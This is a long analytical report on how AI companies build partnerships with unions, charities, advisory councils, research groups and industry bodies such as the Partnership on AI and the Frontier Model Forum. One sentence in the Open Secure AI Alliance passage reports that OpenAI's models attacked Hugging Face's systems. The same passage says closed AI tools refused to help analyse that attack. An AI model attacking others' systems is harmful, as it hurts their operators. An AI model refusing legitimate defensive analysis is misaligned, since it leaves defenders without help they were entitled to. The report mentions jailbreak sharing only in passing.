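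The partnership staff then list the organisations with an interest in the bill, recording each one's likely position, what it knows and which legislators pay attention to it. This stakeholder map has 30 entries. One is a consumer group that distrusts the company but has many members in the committee chair's district. Another is a university cybersecurity centre that has studied how hospitals report computer failures. A third is a startup association, included because it will probably oppose the bill.

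The company chooses partners for different purposes. It approaches the cybersecurity centre for evidence and the consumer group as an unlikely ally. Its lobbyists will talk to the startup association mainly to find out whether any amendment would satisfy it. Its partnership staff also pick ten other groups, most of which have supported similar bills.

At a briefing for the 12 groups, an engineer explains how the company detects incidents and which ones it would have to report. The consumer group objects that the proposed definition covers attacks on power stations but leaves out cases where a chatbot seriously injures one person. The partnership staff take this objection to their policy colleagues, who agree to add serious injuries to individuals. If they had refused, the campaign would probably have gone ahead without the consumer group.

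The company's lawyers review any letter to the committee before it is sent. They check what the company must disclose about its lobbying and whether it funds any of the groups. They also look for antitrust problems if rival developers are involved. The communications staff make sure the letter agrees with the company's earlier public statements. Any partner that is a charity must count the letter towards its lobbying limit.

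Seven of the 12 groups sign the letter, including the consumer group, which rewrites a paragraph before signing. The cybersecurity centre doesn't sign letters on legislation, but its director accepts the committee's invitation to testify. The director criticises one part of the bill that the company likes, as an independent witness is free to do.

After the hearing, the campaign manager records who signed, who testified and which amendments the committee adopted. The partnership staff note that they promised the consumer group another briefing in the autumn. The legislature passes the bill with the new definition, and the company's leadership receives a report describing the campaign as a success.

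Real campaigns are less orderly. For example, a trade association might circulate a letter against the bill in the sixth week, and the campaign manager would need a response from several departments within days.

### Relationships and deadlines

Anthropic's division of labour can create conflict between colleagues. The External Affairs Manager has to build trust over years while accepting that "campaign strategy is driven by others". The campaign manager needs support by a particular date. If the consumer group in the example had asked for another week to consult its members, the External Affairs Manager would have wanted to wait, but the campaign manager would have wanted an answer.

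The advertisements don't show whether the campaign manager's or the External Affairs Manager's view would prevail if they disagreed. The campaign manager coordinates other teams "without direct authority", so the two might have to ask a more senior colleague to decide. Anthropic offered the campaign manager $30,000 more for roughly similar experience, which may mean that it gives the campaign role more weight, or may simply reflect that role's wider duties.

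Responsibilities also overlap. The coalitions director and the campaign manager both build coalitions, and Anthropic also expects the lobbyist who deals with House Democrats to use third-party groups in campaigns. Without good coordination, a think tank could hear from three Anthropic employees about the same bill. The list Central Policy uses to track partnerships should help prevent this if everyone keeps it up to date.

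The roles are still worth separating because someone who isn't responsible for passing the bill can more easily tell colleagues that a request would damage a relationship. In Microsoft's combined post, the person who wants the votes also decides how hard to press the partner. But the combined post gives partners a single contact who knows the company's whole position and can answer for it.

### Listening and activating

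A deeper conflict is between listening to outside groups and enlisting them in the company's advocacy. OpenAI tells applicants for its external affairs post that the work "is not about one-way education" and that they will hear outside groups' concerns and pass them on. The person hired must also find credible third-party voices and local success stories to support the company's federal and state advocacy. Anthropic's External Affairs Manager likewise reports on a community's views and then "activates" it for a campaign.

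These duties are compatible when the company and its partner agree, but they can conflict when the partner has doubts. A civil rights group that explains its doubts candidly may improve the company's proposal, but it also tells the company which arguments the company's opponents will use and which of the group's allies might be persuaded. Microsoft openly asks its senior director to collect "strategic intelligence" from outside contacts. A careful partner might therefore tell the company less, and the company would learn less from the relationship.

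Product teams probably listen to outside advisers more genuinely than teams that work on legislation. Their staff don't need groups to sign a letter before a hearing, and OpenAI's Product Policy post requires a record of how advice informs decisions. No OpenAI or Anthropic job advertisement for partnership work on legislation lists an equivalent duty. But product advisers mostly influence what a chatbot may do, not which laws the company supports, so a company could take their advice on self-harm seriously while ignoring every civil society group's advice on liability.

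Reporting on OpenAI also gives a harsher picture than its advertisements do. For *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, including former OpenAI employees and lawmakers, who mostly confirmed Lehane's reputation as a ruthless political operator. Lapowsky reports that in the previous year OpenAI had fought state regulation and subpoenaed critics. A friend and former colleague of Lehane, imitating his attitude, described him as ready to sue every non-profit funded by a competing billionaire. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Lehane wanted AI's disruption to benefit people and brought "substantive solutions" to the debate.

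The profile is limited evidence. Many of its sources were anonymous, and Lapowsky acknowledges that it is often hard to know whether Lehane had any part in a particular tactic. It was also published in March 2026, four months before OpenAI advertised its operating model, so it doesn't cover how staff have applied the model since. Still, it suggests that a group deciding whether to work with OpenAI should consider how the company treats its opponents as well as how its partnership staff behave in meetings.

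### Measuring impact

Both companies want to measure this work. Anthropic asks its Lead to design systems that track and improve the partnerships, and to decide how the team reports impact to company leadership. Its coalitions director has the harder job of tracking how coalitions affect policy. OpenAI wants records of "relationship health", outcomes, commitments, risks and follow-ups.

Managers can use such records to check whether staff did what they planned. In the invented campaign, they would see that the company briefed 12 groups, seven signed the letter and the consumer group is still waiting for its second briefing. The records also protect partners, because when an employee leaves, the company is less likely to forget a promise they made if it is in a shared file.

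The company can't easily show that the campaign changed the law. The committee chair may have decided to support the bill before the letter arrived. Most of the groups had supported similar bills, so several might have written to the committee anyway. The company also can't observe what the legislature would have done without the campaign. Anthropic's campaign manager is supposed to look for "leading indicators", or early signs of progress, and a legislator adopting a partner's wording would be a fairly good one. The number of signatures is a weaker indicator, since it mostly measures how many groups the company asked and how carefully it chose them.

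A poor measure can also change how staff behave. If managers reward signatures, staff have a reason to return to friendly groups and avoid critics who might take a year to persuade. "Relationship health" could cause the same problem if OpenAI uses it to mean that the partner usually agrees, because a group that gives the company frank criticism every month would score badly.

Success in a local pilot project can be weak evidence for a wider policy. A pilot may show that an AI tool helped 200 job seekers write better applications, but that result is little help in deciding whether the state should exempt the tool's developer from liability. The company would need separate evidence for the exemption, even if the pilot's participants were happy to speak in favour of it.

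Staff could better estimate their influence if, before approaching a group, they wrote down what they expected it to do without their help. They could then compare this forecast with what the group did, and ask its leaders what had made a difference. The forecasts would be imperfect, and partners might be too polite to answer honestly, but managers could at least tell which groups the company had persuaded and which had already agreed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions such forecasts in its advertisements.

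## What forms do partnerships with individual organisations take?

A developer's list of partners may include a union that receives millions of dollars, a psychologist who advises on a chatbot and a charity that sent someone to a briefing. These relationships differ in what the developer gives and what it still controls. A larger gift doesn't always bring more control. Microsoft is giving a teachers' union $12.5 million and has promised not to influence the lessons it funds. OpenAI's advisory council on well-being costs far less to run, and OpenAI still makes every decision.

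### Grants and model credits

In the simplest arrangement, a developer pays for work that the recipient runs. In one small example, Microsoft gave the National Education Association (NEA), the largest US teachers' union, $325,000 for short online courses on AI, according to Castanet's *Big Tech is paying millions to train teachers on AI*. The union hoped to train at least 10,000 members in one school year. Educators design and lead the courses, which have to cover tools from several companies, and the union owns the materials. Daaiyah Bilal, the NEA's senior director of education policy, said the union had tailored the partnership "very surgically" because it knew what a technology company could gain from publicity for its products.

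Bigger programmes are harder to value because they mix money with products. Microsoft's $4 billion initiative covers AI training, research and gifts of its own tools, including Copilot tools for every school district and community college in Washington state. Google has promised $1 billion for AI education and job training, a total that includes free access to Gemini for US high schools. Schools can't spend their share of either total on whatever they need most.

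Model credits, which are prepaid use of a developer's AI, have the same drawback. They cost the developer only the computing, which may be much less than the listed price. The recipient can't spend them on salaries or on a rival's model. If it builds a tool that relies on them, it has to start paying or rebuild the tool when they run out. But credits are nearly as good as cash for an organisation that would have bought the service anyway.

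A gift of shares can give the groups that depend on it a financial interest in the developer's success. In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). If such a fund keeps its shares, it can pay out more when the company does well.

### The teachers' academy

Joint programmes need more planning than grants because the developer and its partner share the work. Anthropic's *Policy Programs & Partnerships, Global Impact*, an advertisement for a London post, asks for someone to design each programme's scope, deliverables, governance and measurement. OpenAI's *Workforce Program Manager, Global Affairs* describes a similar job, which includes agreeing with partners on success metrics and reporting, and arranging renewals. What the partner must report affects its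 work, since a group that has to report how many people it trained will probably spend its time on training.

The best documented joint programme is the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced on 8 July 2025. The AFT is the second-largest teachers' union, with about 1.8 million members. The academy plans to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the US, by 2030. Its first centre is in New York, at the headquarters of the AFT's local affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers.

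Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million over five years and Anthropic $500,000. OpenAI is contributing $8 million in cash and $2 million in engineering support, computing and technical guidance, according to its *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025). The contributions total $23 million, or $57.50 per teacher if the academy reaches its target of 400,000 teachers.

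The AFT made the first approach. Its president, Randi Weingarten, met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in 2023, and later contacted OpenAI so that the training wouldn't depend on one company's tools. Weingarten told Castanet that nobody else was helping. Under terms much like the NEA's, educators design and lead the training, and the union owns it. At an AFT session in San Antonio, about 50 teachers tried Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT and Copilot, although Google doesn't fund the academy.

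The companies get access to teachers. OpenAI offers the academy's staff priority access to its education tools, credits for building their own, and help with connecting AI to schools' learning systems. Gerry Petrella, a Microsoft public policy manager, said in Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) that companies would benefit by using teachers' feedback to improve their products. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, made the same point more critically, saying that teachers would be training the companies' products as much as the academy was training teachers.

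The headline sums are public, but *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical blog post written for union members, found that nobody had published the contracts or a full account of the money. The union's 2024 convention had approved engagement with technology developers in general terms, without mentioning Microsoft. The post also says that the AFT took more than $7.3 million from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, and ended that partnership because ordinary members deeply distrusted the foundation's approach to education.

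The academy held its first training session on 18 March 2026, according to Education Week (2026). *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?* (Shen, 2026) reported that teachers at a workshop in May saw promise in AI for planning lessons but worried that it would weaken students' critical thinking.

The union's position then hardened. On 27 May, Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, a ban on companion chatbots for students under 16 and a tax on the largest technology companies. The union's plan also asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, even though they fund the AFT's own academy. In *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*, Sparks (2026) reported that Weingarten thought the companies had "kept their promises" to stay out of the curriculum. They had been slower to accept the academy's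 privacy and safety standards because doing so would have meant changing their products.

This is fairly good evidence that the companies did not buy the union's agreement. However, the union can risk criticising its funders because it has 1.8 million dues-paying members. A small charity that relied on a developer for half its budget might not take that risk.

### The union's privacy contracts

On 7 September 2026, Weingarten and Smith signed a contract that sets privacy and safety rules for Microsoft's AI products in schools. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), Microsoft may not train AI models on data from students or teachers, with a narrow exception for safety and security. It may not offer students chatbots that simulate friendship, and it must report data breaches within 72 hours. Schools control how long Microsoft keeps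 their data.

The agreement has several gaps, although AFT's announcement quoted Weingarten calling it "iron-clad". It covers only AI products designed and marketed mainly for education, which excludes general office software even when schools use it. A school district gets the protections only if it asks for them. Microsoft may still use de-identified technical data to improve its products, though not to train generative models. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, points out that current AI models can often identify people from supposedly anonymous data by combining background facts and writing style. Microsoft has until the end of 2027 to obtain a certificate in AI management, and the contract expires after two years unless both sides renew it.

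If Microsoft commits a serious breach, it first gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. Senior people on both sides must then discuss any disagreement before the union can revoke the company's participation. The union may announce a revocation publicly, but it normally has to give Microsoft five business days to comment on a statement that names it. Microsoft can't veto the statement. The right to comment appears in the passage on revocation, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary criticism such as Weingarten's speech in May.

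The academy would be enforcing these rules against the company that provides more than half of its announced funding. School districts can partly address this problem, because a district that adds the protections to its own Microsoft contract can enforce them, cancel after a serious breach and seek damages regardless of what the academy does. Microsoft has also agreed to defend the academy and the AFT if a district or user sues them over Microsoft's educational products, which gives the union some protection in return for endorsing the standard.

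Anthropic signed a binding agreement with the AFT and its New York affiliate on 9 November (AFT, 2026). When the company launched a version of its chatbot for teachers that July, it had promised in *Claude for Teachers* to align its terms with standards the union was developing. A month later it clarified that teachers who uploaded students' work might still break federal privacy law unless their district had approved it. The episode is a good argument for a contract, because the earlier promise left teachers unsure what they could do.

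OpenAI, which calls itself the academy's founding partner, was still negotiating in September. The union announced the companies' grants 14 months before any of them signed the standard, so it evidently did not make signing a condition of accepting their money. Such a condition might have secured the rules sooner, but the union had not yet written them when it announced the grants.

### RAISE US

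A developer can also be one of an organisation's many funders. RAISE US is the largest example. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat who was US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched it on 25 June 2026 to help workers whose jobs AI changes or removes. It began with agreements in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says RAISE US will test new kinds of training and new incentives for employers to retrain staff, then expand whatever works best.

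RAISE US started with more than $500 million, and its main partners included Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A New Group Wants to Help People Adapt and Still Have Jobs* (2026). *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026) reported that by 29 October Google, Apple, AT&T, Walmart and the Bezos family had raised the total to more than $735 million. The goal is $1 billion, and the contributions so far are pledges over several years. The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job* puts the AI spending that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 at $725 billion, or about $1 billion every half day.

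In Arkansas, RAISE US supports an AI career service that directs students and job seekers towards training and employers. In Maryland, it will help a service programme for recent high school graduates expand into healthcare and other fields short of workers. RAISE US plans to judge its work by whether people find and keep good jobs. This is a much better measure than the number who finish a course, but the first pilots are too recent to have produced employment results.

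Raimondo is the organisation's chief executive. The advisory board includes Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, and several well-known economists. It also includes the investor Stephen Schwarzman, whose foundation is one of the funders, so at least one backer also has a formal advisory role.

Funders have the most at stake in the group's policy work. Its Policy Lab will turn the results of its experiments into recommendations for federal and state governments, and the group is already exploring changes to corporate taxes. It could recommend a tax credit for employers that retrain workers, which many of its funders could claim, or a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, which many of them would have to pay.

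RAISE US names its backers but not how much each one gives, so outsiders can't tell whether AI developers provide a tenth of the money or most of it. With more than two dozen funders, the group could survive if one left over a disagreement. Having many funders protects it less on questions where they agree. As The Decoder notes, many of them profit from the rapid spread of AI, so a proposal to slow that spread could offend many of them at once.

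### Advisory councils

Outside experts on an advisory council give a company advice that it is free to ignore. The company usually chooses the members, decides what to show them and sets the timetable. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced one such group on 14 October, made up of researchers who study how technology affects emotions and mental health. Their role is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally while developing parental controls for ChatGPT.

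On the day OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At a meeting in January 2026, OpenAI told the council that it was going ahead despite members' concerns.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes the members as unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would gain access to adult chats. OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have let about 12 million of them into those chats.

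In March OpenAI delayed the feature, saying that other products had priority. The newspaper's sources also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. The council's warning may have added to those concerns, but no public evidence shows that it changed the decision, and OpenAI still intended to release the feature later. In the clearest documented case, therefore, the council could object but could not stop the company.

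It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the members or lets them publish their advice. The public learned about the January meeting from unnamed people who spoke to a reporter, not from a statement by the council. This suggests that members either can't speak openly or prefer not to. Either way, OpenAI can say it consults experts on well-being without the public knowing what they recommended. A rule letting the council publish its advice and requiring OpenAI to reply in writing would place little burden on the company and make the council much more informative.

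A temporary commission that OpenAI appointed to advise on its non-profit arm had more distance from the company. It toured communities in California, collected comments online and published a report. Value the Markets' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* reports that the commission's members decided early on to have no contact with Altman, to protect their independence. They could do this because they were asking how the non-profit should serve the public. A council on product safety can't keep the same distance, since it has to know what the company is about to release.

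A council can also fail before it gives any advice. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, then dissolved it nine days later. Many employees had objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google had wanted a range of political views, a reasonable aim for such a body, but it had not persuaded its staff to accept her appointment.

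### Company-funded research

Research partnerships range from studies that company staff write with academics to studies that a company funds but takes no part in. In a co-authored study, the company can supply data that no outsider has, but its employees also help choose the questions and word the conclusions. OpenAI wants its academic partnerships to focus on social science and the real-world effects of AI.

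The American Federation of Teachers' contract with Microsoft requires the company to fund, within 12 months, a peer-reviewed study of how well AI products in schools work for different groups of students. The academy or an independent university chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods, conclusions and publication. Microsoft's data scientists may advise them, but the company may not select or remove researchers, or edit, delay or suppress their findings.

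These protections are strong, and other organisations could copy them, but they don't give the researchers data. The contract doesn't require Microsoft to collect or use student data for the study, and it lists public datasets, artificial data and privacy-protected summaries as alternatives. There are good privacy reasons for this, but the researchers could be free to publish and still be unable to find out how the products perform with real students. If Microsoft failed to fund the study, only the academy and the union could complain, and only through the contract's process of notice and consultation.

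### Convenings and briefings

Meetings take fewer resources than any other form of partnership. In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO union federation announced a partnership to inform labour leaders about AI, bring workers' views into its development and help shape public policy on workers' skills. Microsoft's AI experts would run learning sessions for labour leaders, and the company would host "labor summits".

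The most concrete term, which did not concern AI, was Microsoft's promise to stay neutral when the federation's member unions tried to organise workers. Unions can check whether a company has kept such a promise, and it may matter more to them than briefings. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* found no public account of what happened at the summits planned for early 2024, or of who paid for union leaders to attend.

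The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and Microsoft held a three-day symposium in August 2024, where teachers discussed AI tools with Microsoft employees. OpenAI co-sponsored the union's next symposium in July 2025. Unions can also use such events to recruit members. The AFT's San Antonio affiliate reported that three people joined the union at a training session it ran with Microsoft in June 2024.

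A developer can also hold events with a foundation. OpenAI's *Helping K–12 educators build practical AI skills* (2026) announced a summer skills event with the Walton Family Foundation for teachers and school administrators. RAISE US brought more than 50 leaders from technology companies, unions, universities and government to Brown University in October 2026.

The host of a meeting generally chooses the guests and the agenda, and the meeting creates no obligations unless the parties write them down. Meetings can still be useful, particularly to a small group that has no other way to question an engineer. But a company can describe almost any meeting as consultation, and outsiders have very little to check.

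### The terms compared

| Arrangement | Money | Who decides | Freedom to publish | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's grant to the NEA | $325,000 | The union's educators | The union owns the materials | The sum and main terms |
| Teachers' academy | $23 million over five years, partly in kind | The union's educators | The union owns the materials and openly criticises its funders | Each company's sum, but not the funding contracts as of August 2025 |
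| Microsoft's privacy contract | No grant to the union; Microsoft pays for a study | Both sides; the union can revoke after consultation | Microsoft may comment before the union announces a revocation | The contract |
| School AI study | Microsoft pays; no sum in the contract | Independent researchers | Full | The terms; findings still to come |
| RAISE US | More than $735 million in pledges | Its own leaders | Unclear | Funders' names, but not their sums |
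| OpenAI's well-being council | Members' pay unclear | OpenAI | Unclear | Members' names and role, but not their advice |
| Microsoft and AFL-CIO meetings | Unclear | Microsoft hosts | Unclear | The goals, but little about the meetings |

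## How do industry bodies and mixed-membership bodies work?

Developers also join standing organisations that their competitors belong to. The American Federation of Teachers could negotiate its own terms with Microsoft, but a group that joins one of these bodies must accept existing rules on who votes, who pays and what the body may campaign for. The Partnership on AI gives companies and non-profits equal numbers of board seats. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can build frontier models. General trade associations lobby for a much wider range of firms, many of which use AI but don't develop it.

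### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a 501(c)(3) charity. Its first funding was multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. PAI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out rules meant to stop these companies from controlling it. The board must have equal numbers of directors from non-profits and companies, so six non-profit directors joined the six from the founding companies, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. The board approves the general research strategy and every new member, but directors don't decide the conclusions of individual projects. Companies pay an annual contribution, and PAI treats their main gifts as general support that they can't reserve for a particular programme.

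These rules make it hard for a company to pay the Partnership on AI (PAI) for a particular finding. They offer less protection if several companies threaten to stop paying, because corporate money made up 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025, by its own account. Philanthropy supplied the other 47%, and in May 2026 a group of charitable funders called Humanity AI gave PAI another $500,000.

Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists about 140 partners. They include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the ACLU, UNICEF, the BBC, JPMorganChase and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic is not on the list. Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, chairs the board.

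PAI mostly produces voluntary guidance, including practices for labelling and sharing AI-generated media, advice on releasing large AI models safely, and guidelines on sharing AI's economic gains with workers. In 2020 it announced a public database of harmful incidents involving AI. Its recent work concentrates on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One report found that the software used to build agents doesn't consistently create the records a business would need to monitor those agents.

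### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined PAI in 2019 and left in October 2020. It had been wary of voluntary commitments from the start. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, Access Now called ethical principles a first step that needed to be followed by binding safeguards.

In its letter resigning from PAI, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had hoped to influence companies' behaviour, but had not seen PAI change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so widely that PAI's publications were of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and accepted that PAI would never call for one.

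Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. As an example of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge overseen by PAI (VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*). She also said that PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but she declined to name them. This is weak evidence, because a company can enter a research challenge without changing any product, and nobody outside PAI can check the unnamed examples.

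Lyons said PAI had stayed silent on facial recognition because it chose its issues case by case, according to where it could have the most effect. But PAI had already opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial, so it was capable of rejecting a technology. Facial recognition was a harder case because Amazon and Microsoft, two of PAI's founders, were among the best-known companies selling it. There is no public evidence that either company blocked a position, and they may not have needed to, because PAI looks for consensus and companies hold half the board seats.

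Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to US police in June 2020, during mass protests over racial justice. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all PAI members, had led or supported efforts in their own names to ban the technology in cities, state legislatures and Congress. The timing suggests that public pressure did more to change the companies' behaviour than discussions inside PAI did.

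Later evidence of change comes mainly from PAI itself. Eighteen organisations that support its framework on AI-generated media have submitted case studies of how they applied it, and Google was among the last to do so. The studies are more informative than a signature on a list of principles, but the organisations chose to take part and supplied their own accounts. A case study also can't show what a company would have done without the framework.

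Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch all belonged to PAI in 2020, but none of them is on its 2025 partner list. The list doesn't show when or why they left, so their departures can't be counted as further protests. PAI has set up a council of outside researchers to advise it on the independence and rigour of its work. Membership may still be worthwhile for a group that wants to improve the wording of industry guidance, but a group that wants to ban a product will probably do better elsewhere, since the companies selling it may sit on the board.

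### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has no civil society members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies were still its only members at the end of 2025, so it did not include xAI (now SpaceXAI) or any Chinese developer.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum's *Membership* adds safety conditions. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for managing those risks, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside safety research and help fund the Forum for at least three years.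 These conditions exclude companies that deny the risks, but a company that has never delayed a release can still meet them, because they only require a process that could do so.

As a 501(c)(6), the Forum could lobby without limit, but it says it doesn't lobby. It responds to government consultations, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, gave evidence to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Federal disclosure law generally doesn't count committee testimony or public consultation comments as lobbying, so the Forum can inform policy in these ways and still say it doesn't lobby.

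Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board that includes Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and policy directors from Google DeepMind and Meta. The people overseeing the Forum's technical advice are therefore often the same people who handle regulation for its members. This can help a good safety practice spread quickly through the companies, but it also gives them a chance to agree on a comfortable standard before a legislature writes a stricter one.

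Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports as of July 2026. Most explain how to test models for dangerous abilities, set thresholds for action and protect models from theft. One brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into information for the public, for trusted experts and for the company alone. Such advice is useful to regulators, who have rarely seen the tests, but the companies have an interest in how much is kept private.

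The Forum's revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million programme funded by the Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant helped the non-profit SecureBio produce a 322-question test of how well AI models can help with difficult laboratory work on viruses. Researchers and governments outside the Forum can benefit from the test without having to trust the Forum's members.

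### Sharing information about copied models

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information on weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that a year later they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

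In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story, reported that the three companies were using the Forum for a more commercial purpose, to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models because it is much cheaper than starting from nothing. It becomes adversarial when an outsider does it without permission, usually by sending the stronger model huge numbers of questions.

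Sharing records makes such copying easier to catch. For example, if Anthropic blocks a network of suspicious accounts, the same people may move to Gemini. With Anthropic's information, Google could recognise them sooner. Cybersecurity companies have long exchanged similar warnings about attackers.

The companies describe copying as a national security problem, partly because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen. Copying also threatens their profits. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not shown how much of China's progress depends on such distillation. The Forum's members have so far cooperated most on measures that serve both safety and profit, which is poor evidence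 that they would cooperate on a measure that cost them sales.

Even this cooperation is limited, because the companies are unsure what antitrust law allows. Warning a competitor about an attack is fairly safe, but agreeing on which customers to refuse would be much riskier.

### The AI Alliance

Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. It promotes open AI development, in which outsiders can download and adapt a model instead of only using it through the developer's service. The members included chipmakers such as AMD and Intel, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and universities such as Yale and Imperial College London. They planned to develop tests, safety tools and teaching materials, and to inform public debate about AI.

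ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* pointed out that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the alliance. The split partly follows business models. Hardware companies can sell more chips if many firms run their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by charging for access to theirs. Meta limited its openness by requiring very large competitors to get permission to use its Llama 2 model. Five months after the alliance launched, Meta also joined the Frontier Model Forum, making it a member of both groups.

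In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia started another group for the same cause, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which focuses on cybersecurity and had at least 38 companies within days, including IBM and Hugging Face (The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, 2026). Rumours were circulating that US regulators might ban some open models. Nvidia argued that defenders needed such models, citing an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had used an open model to investigate because closed tools refused to analyse the attack. The incident supports Nvidia's case, but it doesn't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

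### When a company and its trade association disagree

A general trade association has to choose one position for members that may want different things. Its members might include a developer that already does what an AI bill requires, a startup that can't afford to, and a bank that only buys AI software. The association's staff often take the position that most members can accept, or the one favoured by the few members who care most. A developer that disagrees can announce its own view, but its dues still help pay the association's lobbyists.

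Some associations give companies even less formal responsibility. Chamber of Progress, a technology group that describes itself as centre-left, says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. A company can then truthfully say it did not approve a campaign it helped fund.

A company can belong to an industry association while publicly disagreeing with it, as Nike did over climate policy in 2009. That year the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, opposed federal plans to regulate greenhouse gases under existing clean air law. Apple supported regulating emissions and resigned its membership in October over the Chamber's opposition. Nike gave up its board seat but remained a member, saying it would argue for climate legislation from inside.

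AI developers can also disagree with their own trade associations. TechNet and other trade groups have opposed bills that some technology companies could accept, including California's 2025 bill on children's chatbots. A company's public disagreement may be sincere, since a company that belongs to an association for its work on tax or immigration can't expect to win every argument about AI. The arrangement can also suit a company that wants credit for supporting a rule but hopes it will fail.

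Outsiders can sometimes tell these situations apart by asking what the company did inside the association. When the association sends members a draft letter about a bill for comment, a company that supports the bill can ask the association to stay neutral. The company can also publish that request, as Apple published its reasons for leaving. If the company does neither, legislators have good reason to give its endorsement of the bill less weight.

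### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law affects all these bodies because their members compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may generally lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition, but they may not reach the same result by private agreement. The Supreme Court established the protection for joint lobbying in 1961, in a case about railroads that campaigned against truckers.

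Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification, such as agreements to limit output. Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause in AI development could be illegal per se, because the companies would be agreeing to stop making and releasing products.

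Felstead assesses the legal risk of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is riskier but defensible. A formal agreement between the companies is the riskiest option. The features that would make a pause believable, such as commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

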